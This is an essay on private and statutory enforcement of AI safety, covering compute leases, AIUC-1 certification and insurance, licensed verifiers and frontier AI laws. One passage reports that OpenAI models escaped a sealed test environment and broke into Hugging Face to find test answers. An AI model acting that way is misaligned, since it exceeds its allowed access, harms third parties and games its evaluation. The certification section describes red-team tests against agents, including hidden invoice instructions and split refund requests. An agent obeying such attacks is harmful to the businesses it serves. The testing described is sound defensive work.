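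The commercial terms are better documented, though they have changed. The table draws on Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | Price | How the lease can end |
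|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | Not given | Not given |
| Early May | Musk's posts | Not given | SpaceX can reclaim the compute if the AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's share prospectus | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk's posts | Not given | 180-day lease, then 90 days' notice |
| June | SpaceX's amended prospectus | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
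| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the chips, expected in December | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

The passage that Willison (2026) reproduced from SpaceX's May prospectus covers the price, length and notice period but does not mention harm. A prospectus only summarises a contract, so the full text could contain a clause about harm. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the agreements themselves, partly because either side could leave so easily.

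SpaceX hardly needs a harm clause, because it can leave on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a better offer. A separate clause could let it leave sooner. If Claude caused a disaster in December 2026, the filed terms would let SpaceX give notice on the first agreement in January and on the second in March, so Anthropic could keep some of the chips until the end of May 2027. By comparison, Apple could hold back Grok's next update immediately, without removing the app.

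### A sanction without a standard

SpaceX has a chokepoint and a sanction, but the arrangement lacks most other parts of a contract chain. It has no published standard, so "harm humanity" could describe a model that helps someone build a weapon, one that puts people out of work or one whose politics Musk dislikes. Three months before the deal, he had called Anthropic "evil" and accused it of hating Western civilisation.

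Musk also seems to be the verifier. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make Claude good for humanity, and that "nobody set off my evil detector". The assessor who passed Target before its breach at least had a list of requirements to check. Talking to senior staff produces little evidence about what a model can do, and no rule obliges Musk to do it again when Anthropic releases a new model.

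The filed terms give Anthropic no way to appeal a cutoff. Anthropic could sue for breach of contract if SpaceX cut off the chips early, but probably not if SpaceX gave proper notice, whatever its motive. Willison called the arrangement a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic, presumably with Musk deciding what counts as harm.

Musk has a commercial interest in the answer, because Grok could gain customers if Claude lost computing power. His condition is selective, like Apple's warnings about payment links. It applies to SpaceX's customers, but he did not extend it to Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people months earlier.

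Willison writes that Colossus itself has harmed people, and that its gas turbines at first ran without clean air permits or pollution controls. Reports that Willison finds credible link the data centre to a rise in hospital admissions. People who live nearby did not sign the contract and have no say in how the two companies define harm.

A harm condition could also cover what Anthropic's customers do with Claude, if SpaceX held Anthropic responsible for it. Anthropic has a usage policy for customers, but it estimates that those who violated the policy supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate does not separate dangerous uses from minor breaches, but it suggests how much business Anthropic might lose if a provider demanded strict enforcement.

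### What withdrawal would cost SpaceX

If SpaceX took the chips back and left them idle for three months, it would lose $3.75 billion in rent at the price in the May filing. At the later price of $3.1 billion a month, it would lose $9.3 billion, equal to 64 percent of its total revenue in the third quarter. Most of this would be lost profit, because SpaceX has already paid for the building and would save little except electricity by leaving the data centre idle.

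SpaceX earns more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). It therefore has even more reason than an acquirer to keep a paying customer.

The loss would be smaller if another tenant moved in quickly. SpaceX told the regulator that frontier compute is so scarce that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use the chips for its own models. The second option looks weaker. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

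The cost over a year can be written as

L = m × r + (12 − m) × (r − s)

where L is the revenue SpaceX loses, m is the number of months without a tenant, r is Anthropic's monthly rent and s is the next tenant's. With r at $3.1 billion, the results are as follows.

| Months without a tenant | New rent | Change in SpaceX's revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The same | −$9.3 billion |
| 1 | The same | −$3.1 billion |
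| 1 | 20 percent lower | −$9.9 billion |
| 1 | Double | +$31 billion |

SpaceX's willingness to withdraw therefore depends mainly on the market for chips. It would lose billions by acting on a real danger when chips are plentiful, but when they are scarce it could profit by ending the lease of a developer that had done nothing wrong. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said in November that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could end the agreement and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, as reported in IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news article. Musk replied that, conversely, SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap.

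The 90-day notice period lowers the cost to SpaceX but weakens the sanction. During that time SpaceX collects rent and can look for a new tenant, so the chips might never stand idle, but the supposedly dangerous model can keep running on them. An immediate cut-off would stop the model sooner, at least on those chips, but it would cost SpaceX more and hurt innocent businesses that use Claude.

Musk has since made the threat less believable. In July he wrote that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that seriously hurt it, even though it is a competitor (*马斯克对这家公司态度大变，称搞垮它不是我的风格* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网). In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027, he said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that he expected the opposite to happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)). An investor told Roytburg that the provision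 matters less than "who's running the provision". A developer cannot plan its safety work around a condition that depends so much on who enforces it.

SpaceX's hold will probably be strongest in 2027. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing costs. It does not name the supplier, but SpaceX earned almost exactly $5.0 billion from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. From January, SpaceX can give notice to end the contract, while much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere will arrive later. Some of that capacity depends on suppliers that have not yet secured financing or approvals. Once those data centres open, Anthropic could leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice too, and would have less reason to accept a safety condition it disliked.

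### Developers that no landlord can reach

Google trains its models in its own data centres. It also rents chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, and either side has a similar right to end the deal after the end of the year (Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). If SpaceX withdrew those chips, Google would have less capacity but could carry on with its own. SpaceX's hold over Grok is even weaker, because the company would have to enforce a rule against itself.

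Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a developer's own data centres as a provider, so that a company could not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. This would work in a statute, which can require reports to a regulator, but not in a contract, because the company would be on both sides of it.

Cloud companies that own part of a developer have a milder form of the same conflict. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Suppose a cloud company owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. If cutting off the developer's compute lowered the developer's value by a tenth, the cloud company would lose $10 billion on its shares, as well as the developer's payments for computing. An investor may have other ways to press for safety, such as talking privately with the developer's managers, but it has a strong reason not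 to cut off the compute.

Foreign providers are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move their work to countries with looser oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Strict duties could also put foreign customers off American cloud companies, especially governments that do not want the US government to see their records. Industry standards that protect privacy might reassure some of them. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it on hardware unconnected to the original provider.

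### When the law makes providers enforce

Under a recent American rule, the government sets the standard and relies on computing providers to apply it. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. A data centre owner that wants to avoid needing a licence now has to know which customers are Chinese and how much computing power they use, and may have to turn some away.

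Unlike Musk's condition, the rule has a written test and a public authority behind it. It also requires only information that providers can observe, namely a customer's identity and how much computing it buys. No one has to judge whether a model is dangerous, so the rule can restrict a harmless Chinese model while leaving a dangerous American one unrestricted.

A safety rule would need a judgement about the model itself, in a form a provider could check. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could confirm that a model has an adequate licence or certificate and refuse to run it otherwise. The provider would only have to read a document, much as an acquirer reads a merchant's attestation, and people with the access and skill to examine the model could do the testing.

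## Certificates, insurance and licensed verifiers for AI

Before a cloud company could check a model's certificate, somebody would have to issue one. AI companies can already buy a certificate for their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or paying refunds with little supervision. The certificate is based on AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC planned to offer a standard, audits and liability insurance together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

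AI companies can sell agents without AIUC's certificate, so AIUC lacks the kind of control that Apple has over apps sold in its App Store. AIUC's standard becomes binding only where customers demand it in their contracts or insurers make it a condition of cover. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares it to SOC 2, a security report that business customers often ask software suppliers to provide. Kvist also expects safer agents to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do.

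A firm whose own insurance policy excludes AI-related damage may want its AI supplier to carry separate cover. By April 2026, American state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to add such exclusions to corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

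### The standard and one of its controls

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains. The table follows Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.

| Domain | What the assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Rules on customers' data, access controls, leaks and unauthorised training |
| Security | Attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions or talk it out of its rules |
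| Safety | Harmful outputs, with outside testing and human review of flagged cases |
| Reliability | Invented answers and unauthorised use of other software |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval procedures, plans for failures and checks on suppliers |
| Society | Guardrails against use in cyberattacks and threats to national security |

One mandatory control, D004, covers tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software such as a payment system. As worded in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, the vendor must appoint outside experts at least every three months to test whether the agent will take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its role. As evidence, the vendor provides a report on the risks, test methods, findings and progress of any fixes.

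AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, works through the risk that an agent pays a refund it should not. Under a related control, D003, the vendor shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on the agent's transactions and the records of its tool calls. The vendor can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. The tester then tries to get past these safeguards.

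Suppose the agent is allowed to refund up to $100. A tester might claim $500, split the claim into five requests of $100, or attach an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay. If the agent pays, the vendor fixes the fault and the tester tries again. The report records the results and the remaining risk, and the company that uses the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

Certification starts with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps the vendor close them and runs the technical tests. An accredited auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sigman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the certified vendor Fin, the certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep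 it valid.

Quarterly tests improve on the yearly PCI assessment, but a harmful change between them would still go unnoticed for about 45 days on average. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a new model version, a changed prompt, a new tool or a wider permission should each trigger a reassessment of the affected parts. That would remove most of that delay if the vendor knows about the change, but a vendor that rents its model from another company may not.

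### From certificate to insurance policy

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced that its voice agents were covered by the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy insures against harm such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The certificate leads to insurance because insurers can use the test results to assess risks they would otherwise know too little about.

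ElevenLabs put its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even this many tests cannot rule out rare failures. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, the tester could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate on similar attempts is below about 0.7 percent. At that rate, an agent that faced 100,000 such attempts in a year would fail about 700 times.

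Adoption has grown since then. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform start up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and that one customer certified an agent for property inquiries in four weeks. On 30 June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes security standards, began letting certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits against the standard, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation to perform such audits.

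None of this shows that certified agents do less harm. No loss data on certified agents is public, and no published study compares them with similar uncertified agents. Kvist has pointed to insurers' willingness to offer cover as a sign of their confidence, but an insurer can profit from a risky agent if the premium is high enough. AIUC could start by publishing the number and cost of claims per million customer conversations. It would also need figures for uncertified agents doing the same work, because careful companies may be the first to seek a certificate, as they probably were with PCI DSS.

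### Deployed agents, not the training of models

AIUC-1 certifies a company's deployed agent, with its particular tools, permissions and data. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether such a deployment is properly controlled. Conversely, a customer who knows that a refund agent is safe still knows little about what the same model could do without the agent's restrictions, or about how its developer trained it.

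The vendor also decides how much of its business the certificate covers. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what counts as one and which one to certify. AIUC did propose a definition to the Financial Stability Board. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the agent, tools and model version they will use.

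An incident in July 2026 fell outside the standard. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to be sealed. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. No customer was using these models as agents, so there was no deployment for AIUC to certify.

A certificate that customers demand protects customers first, and Hugging Face was not a customer in this case. Hugging Face was a non-signatory, and CSIS reports that the company had no contract with OpenAI and therefore little leverage. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed.

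### When the certifier sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the vendor chooses one of them, as a merchant chooses its PCI assessor.

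According to Sigman, AIUC helps the vendor fix its gaps and then tests the result. This creates another conflict of interest, because a failed test may reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. Visa's independence rule for forensic investigators would not allow this arrangement.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes harm. The rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. For small and frequent losses the answer is fairly convincing, but it gets weaker as losses grow, because the policies have a limit. An insurer's expected yearly cost from a flaw that its testers miss is

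cost = s × p × min(H, K)

where p is the chance that the flaw causes harm during the year, H is the size of the harm, K is the policy limit and s is the share of the claim that the insurer keeps rather than passing to other insurers. AIUC's limit is $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. The table compares two invented flaws when AIUC keeps the whole claim, so that s is 1.

| Flaw | Chance of harm in a year | Harm | Expected harm | Expected cost to the insurer |
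|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks customers' records | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The agent can disrupt a payment network | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $50,000 |

The second flaw does 50 times as much expected harm but costs the insurer a quarter as much. An insurer that looked only at claims would spend its testing budget on leaked records. If AIUC paid only a fifth of each claim, its costs would fall to $40,000 for the first flaw and $10,000 for the second, which might be less than it earns from the customer. AIUC relies on partner insurers, so its incentive depends on how it divides losses with them, which buyers should ask about.

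The damage from an AI catastrophe could far exceed AIUC's cover. In a report, the company estimated the direct damage at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. If 100 insured companies each claimed the full $50 million, the policies would pay $5 billion, or 5 percent of the damage. They might all claim at once, because many agents run on the same few models. A start-up could not pay billions from its own funds, and it would not bear any further losses once it was bankrupt.

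### What insurers have done in other industries

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous industries safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of American workplaces, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. After laws in the 1910s made employers liable for injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Better machinery also accounted for part of the decline.

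Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Trout adds that insurers' lawyers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

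Trout is more hopeful, partly because cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout finished this research before joining AIUC as a research fellow. Both sides see a role for public rules, which narrows their disagreement. Trout accepts that insurance needs public rules on disclosure and liability to work well, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard data on AI incidents.

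Both sides also doubt that ordinary insurers will deal with catastrophic risk unprompted. Frontier developers already struggle to insure smaller losses. According to CSIS, OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but predicts that catastrophic risks will need special arrangements such as government backstops.

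One such arrangement is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that frontier developers would own together. Trout argues that each member would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents, and no single member would control the board. Nuclear operators have a mutual, and nuclear insurers, with little data, estimated that a serious incident would occur roughly once every 400 years of reactor operation. That proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time estimated one every 20,000 years. But nuclear insurers worked alongside a strong public regulator, and a mutual of five or six AI companies could also be lenient with its members if all of them wanted to release models quickly.

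### Proposals to license private verifiers

Several proposals would give private verifiers legal authority instead of relying on buyers and insurers. In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and a co-author at Anthropic propose that governments set safety outcomes, license private regulators, and require AI developers to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government could hold them to account if they failed to achieve the outcomes.

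Dean Ball's version is voluntary. Developers that opt in must meet a heightened standard of care, and a private body checks that they do. In return, they are protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when users misuse their models. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation.

Protection from tort suits over misuse might persuade developers to accept stricter checks than the law could impose on them. But someone hurt by a misused model would lose the right to sue its developer, even if the verifier had been too lenient. Washington state's law on card breaches gives similar protection to merchants that pass a PCI assessment. Tort protection also weakens insurance, because if nobody can sue a developer over misuse, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to check for misuse.

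The table shows what has happened to these ideas. The state entries come from the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI also published. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* track the federal bill.

| Proposal | What a verifier's approval would do | Status |
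|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Shield the developer from tort liability | Failed in the latest session |
| Connecticut's pilot | Help the company in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026, with up to five verifiers |
| Virginia's study | Not yet decided | State commission to study the model |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Help the largest developers meet a legal duty | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and in committee in early September |

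The federal bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it rewards certification instead of requiring it.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a developer to hire a licensed verifier if, over the past three years, the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, or no audit. The verifier requirement would start no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier able to do the work.

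The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes control. The test applies well beyond deployed agents, including to developers' internal use of their models. It also leaves much to judgement, since two competent verifiers could agree on a model's dangers and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh them.

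Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. Once licensed, it would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on them. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop using the model.

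The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access or misleading the government. It sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, though the Commerce Department could write rules that make some fixes compulsory. If a verifier subcontracts part of the work, the bill imposes all the same duties on the subcontractor, as a flow-down clause would in a contract.

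### Who should choose the verifier

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Competition is meant to improve verifiers' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier, as critics of the UDRP suspect it does among that system's providers. The problem may be worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. If three verifiers shared six developers equally, each developer would supply half of its verifier's income.

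The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. Trout (2024) designed a scheme of this kind, in which a developer pays a fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power. Unlike AIUC-1, this would cover the training of frontier models. But the recommended fee depends on the amount of computing power used, which is a poor measure of danger.

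Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government would remain in charge. Fathom stresses that the FRONTIER Act holds developers and verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Applicants would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers remain independent.

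In Fortune (2026), Rachel Freedman and Hadfield compared the proposal to the outside checks on aircraft, drugs and company accounts. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because public agencies approve aircraft and drugs, while companies generally choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement AI Frontiers objects to.

The bill would also spare licensed verifiers the pressure that AIUC says keeps it honest. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a seriously injured victim, or the family of someone killed or seriously injured, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without immunity, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it means a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages.

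Mandatory insurance has the same weakness at an earlier stage, because a developer would normally choose its insurer as well and could pick the one with the easiest conditions, as companies did with cyber insurance. A requirement to buy catastrophic cover also fails if no insurer will sell it. As a fallback, Trout proposes a joint underwriting company, through which the government would more or less force insurers to share the risk.

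The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop developers from choosing and paying their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already lets the government order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. It also charges large developers a registration fee. Congress could add a second fee to pay verifiers and let the Commerce Department assign them. With only a few verifiers, however, some developers might have to accept one that also works for a competitor.

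### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside assessors access by agreement, without waiting for Congress. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements with the duties in the FRONTIER Act.

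| | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | All information reasonably necessary for the assessment |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Developer publishes a redacted report, and the government can see the full one |
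| What keeps the assessor in place | The agreement | The agreement | A legal duty to retain a licensed verifier |

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger than the assessors' position at OpenAI, because employees can often come across problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights. The power to redact matters at both companies because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing paragraph protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing result. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and rule on whether the redaction was justified.

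Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners answer to a public regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep embedded assessors, so either company could decline to renew the arrangement, or end it early if its contracts allow. The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this, because a developer could still replace a strict verifier with another licensed one. But the developer would still need a verifier, and the government would already have the strict one's reports.

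## The cases compared and tested against frontier AI requirements

An AI developer can decline to renew its embedded assessors' contracts and keep operating as before, but a shop that rejects the card networks' rules cannot accept card payments. The table compares how much control each arrangement provides and who can challenge it.

| Arrangement | Rule-maker | Chokepoint | Verifier | Heaviest sanction | Appeal | Legal backstop |
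|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card security (PCI DSS) | Council that card networks own | Card networks | Assessor the merchant hires, or the merchant itself | Termination and a MATCH listing | Acquirer can appeal to the network, merchant cannot | Contract law and three state laws |
| App review | Apple | App Store | Apple's staff | Closing the developer's account | Apple's own boards | Unfair competition law, Digital Markets Act |
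| Domain disputes (UDRP) | ICANN | Registrars' records of who holds each name | Panel from a provider the complainant chooses | Loss of the name | Court | National courts |
| SpaceX's lease to Anthropic | Elon Musk | Scarce chips | Elon Musk | Loss of the chips | None in the filed terms | Contract law |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | None of its own | AIUC's testers and an auditor the vendor chooses | Loss of the certificate | Unclear | Contract and insurance law |

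Card networks, Apple, registrars and SpaceX can all cut someone off without going to court first. Only the UDRP lets people outside the contracts start a case, and they must own a trademark.

### Why domain names are easier to police than AI models

Enforcement works best when whoever loses money from a violation can act against it. A trademark owner loses customers to a squatter and will pay to bring a case, so it matters little that ICANN loses nothing. The card networks collect fees whether or not a payment is fraudulent, and leave most of the losses to merchants and banks. Apple even earned money from apps that broke its rules on sexual deepfakes. AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes harm, but only up to the policy limit. SpaceX would probably still receive its rent if Claude injured third parties.

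Violations also differ in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can compare a domain name with a trademark. Stolen card numbers usually show up as fraud within weeks. Finding the deepfake tools behind apps for trying out hairstyles required an investigation. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon may not show up in ordinary use, and even its developer may not know about it until somebody runs the right test.

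Mistakes do less harm when the enforcer can reverse them. Apple let Parler back into its store after three months, and Mastercard can delete a MATCH entry, though neither can restore the business lost in the meantime. A cloud company could delay a model's release by two weeks and then allow it. Taking away a developer's chips in the middle of a training run is harder to reverse, because another customer may have them by the time the developer wins its appeal.

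Finally, the enforcer must be able to afford the sanction. A registrar gives up a few dollars a year when it transfers a name, while SpaceX would give up about $3.1 billion a month if it left Anthropic's chips idle. A supplier is therefore likely to deter AI developers more with a small sanction it would actually use, such as holding back one new model, than with a threat to cut off all their computing.

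### What the laws already require

Three American states and the European Union have laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

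The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to do this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

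| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, under its Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit in January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Tests before release | Publish summaries of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California | Test the model, usually with outside evaluators as well |
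| Protection of weights | Describe security practices | Same as California | Same as California | Use listed measures or equivalents |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No yearly audit, but outside security reviews as appropriate |
| Models used internally | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Same as California | Same as California | Lighter tests throughout development |

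The states also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's bill originally included yearly audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers removed them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from trusting developers' own accounts to checking them independently.

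### Which requirements a contract could enforce

Contracts could extend these duties to companies the laws do not cover, or add checks the laws leave out. How well this would work depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Who could demand it | What that party could check | Credible sanction | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Business customers | That it exists and covers the right topics | Not renewing the contract | Merchant's self-assessment |
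| Dangerous-capability tests | Cloud companies that resell the model | Who ran the tests, for how long and with what access | Delaying the new version | App review, for the procedure only |
| Protection of weights | Insurers, and developers that store weights with a cloud company | Encryption, access records and lists of copies | Higher premiums, or moving the weights | PCI DSS |
| Incident reports | Cloud companies | Victims' complaints and some network records | Suspending the work that caused the incident | Card breach reports |
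| Independent audit | Business customers and insurers | The auditor's report | Refusing to buy or insure | Full PCI assessment |
| Control of internal models | Insurers and cloud companies | Very little without access to the developer's systems | Refusing to insure | Embedded assessors |

A customer can confirm in minutes that a developer has published a **safety framework**. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, but the developer decides what level of danger would make it act. California can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. A customer could write the same duty into its contract and leave if the developer broke it, but the customer would first have to discover the breach. Gupta cites a March 2024 study in which AI image generators produced fake election pictures despite policies against election misinformation. Researchers could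 discover this by using the products, but they can't find out that way whether a developer followed its own rules on when to stop a release.

Cloud companies that resell developers' models to businesses are best placed to enforce **dangerous-capability tests**. They could decline to offer a new version until an outside evaluator had tested it, and they could check the testing against the Code. Under the Code, for example, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A delay is a credible sanction because the cloud company can keep selling the older version, as Apple kept Grok available while rejecting its updates.

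The cloud company could confirm that the tests took place, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The Code leaves that decision to the developer, which must justify it to the AI Office. Yoo suggests measuring acceptable risk against real alternatives instead of demanding zero risk. That works for fraud detection, where a bank can compare an AI system's errors with those of its staff. No similar comparison exists for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. UDRP panels also make difficult judgements, but a wrong one only means that somebody loses a domain name. None of the earlier cases offers a close precedent for judging catastrophic risk.

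### Weights are the closest match to card numbers

Thieves want to copy both card numbers and model weights, so many of the same precautions apply. Under the Code, developers should keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, require multi-factor authentication, and review who has access at least every six months. They should also check the backgrounds of staff who could reach the weights. An assessor could mark most of these items as in place or not in place, as a PCI assessor does.

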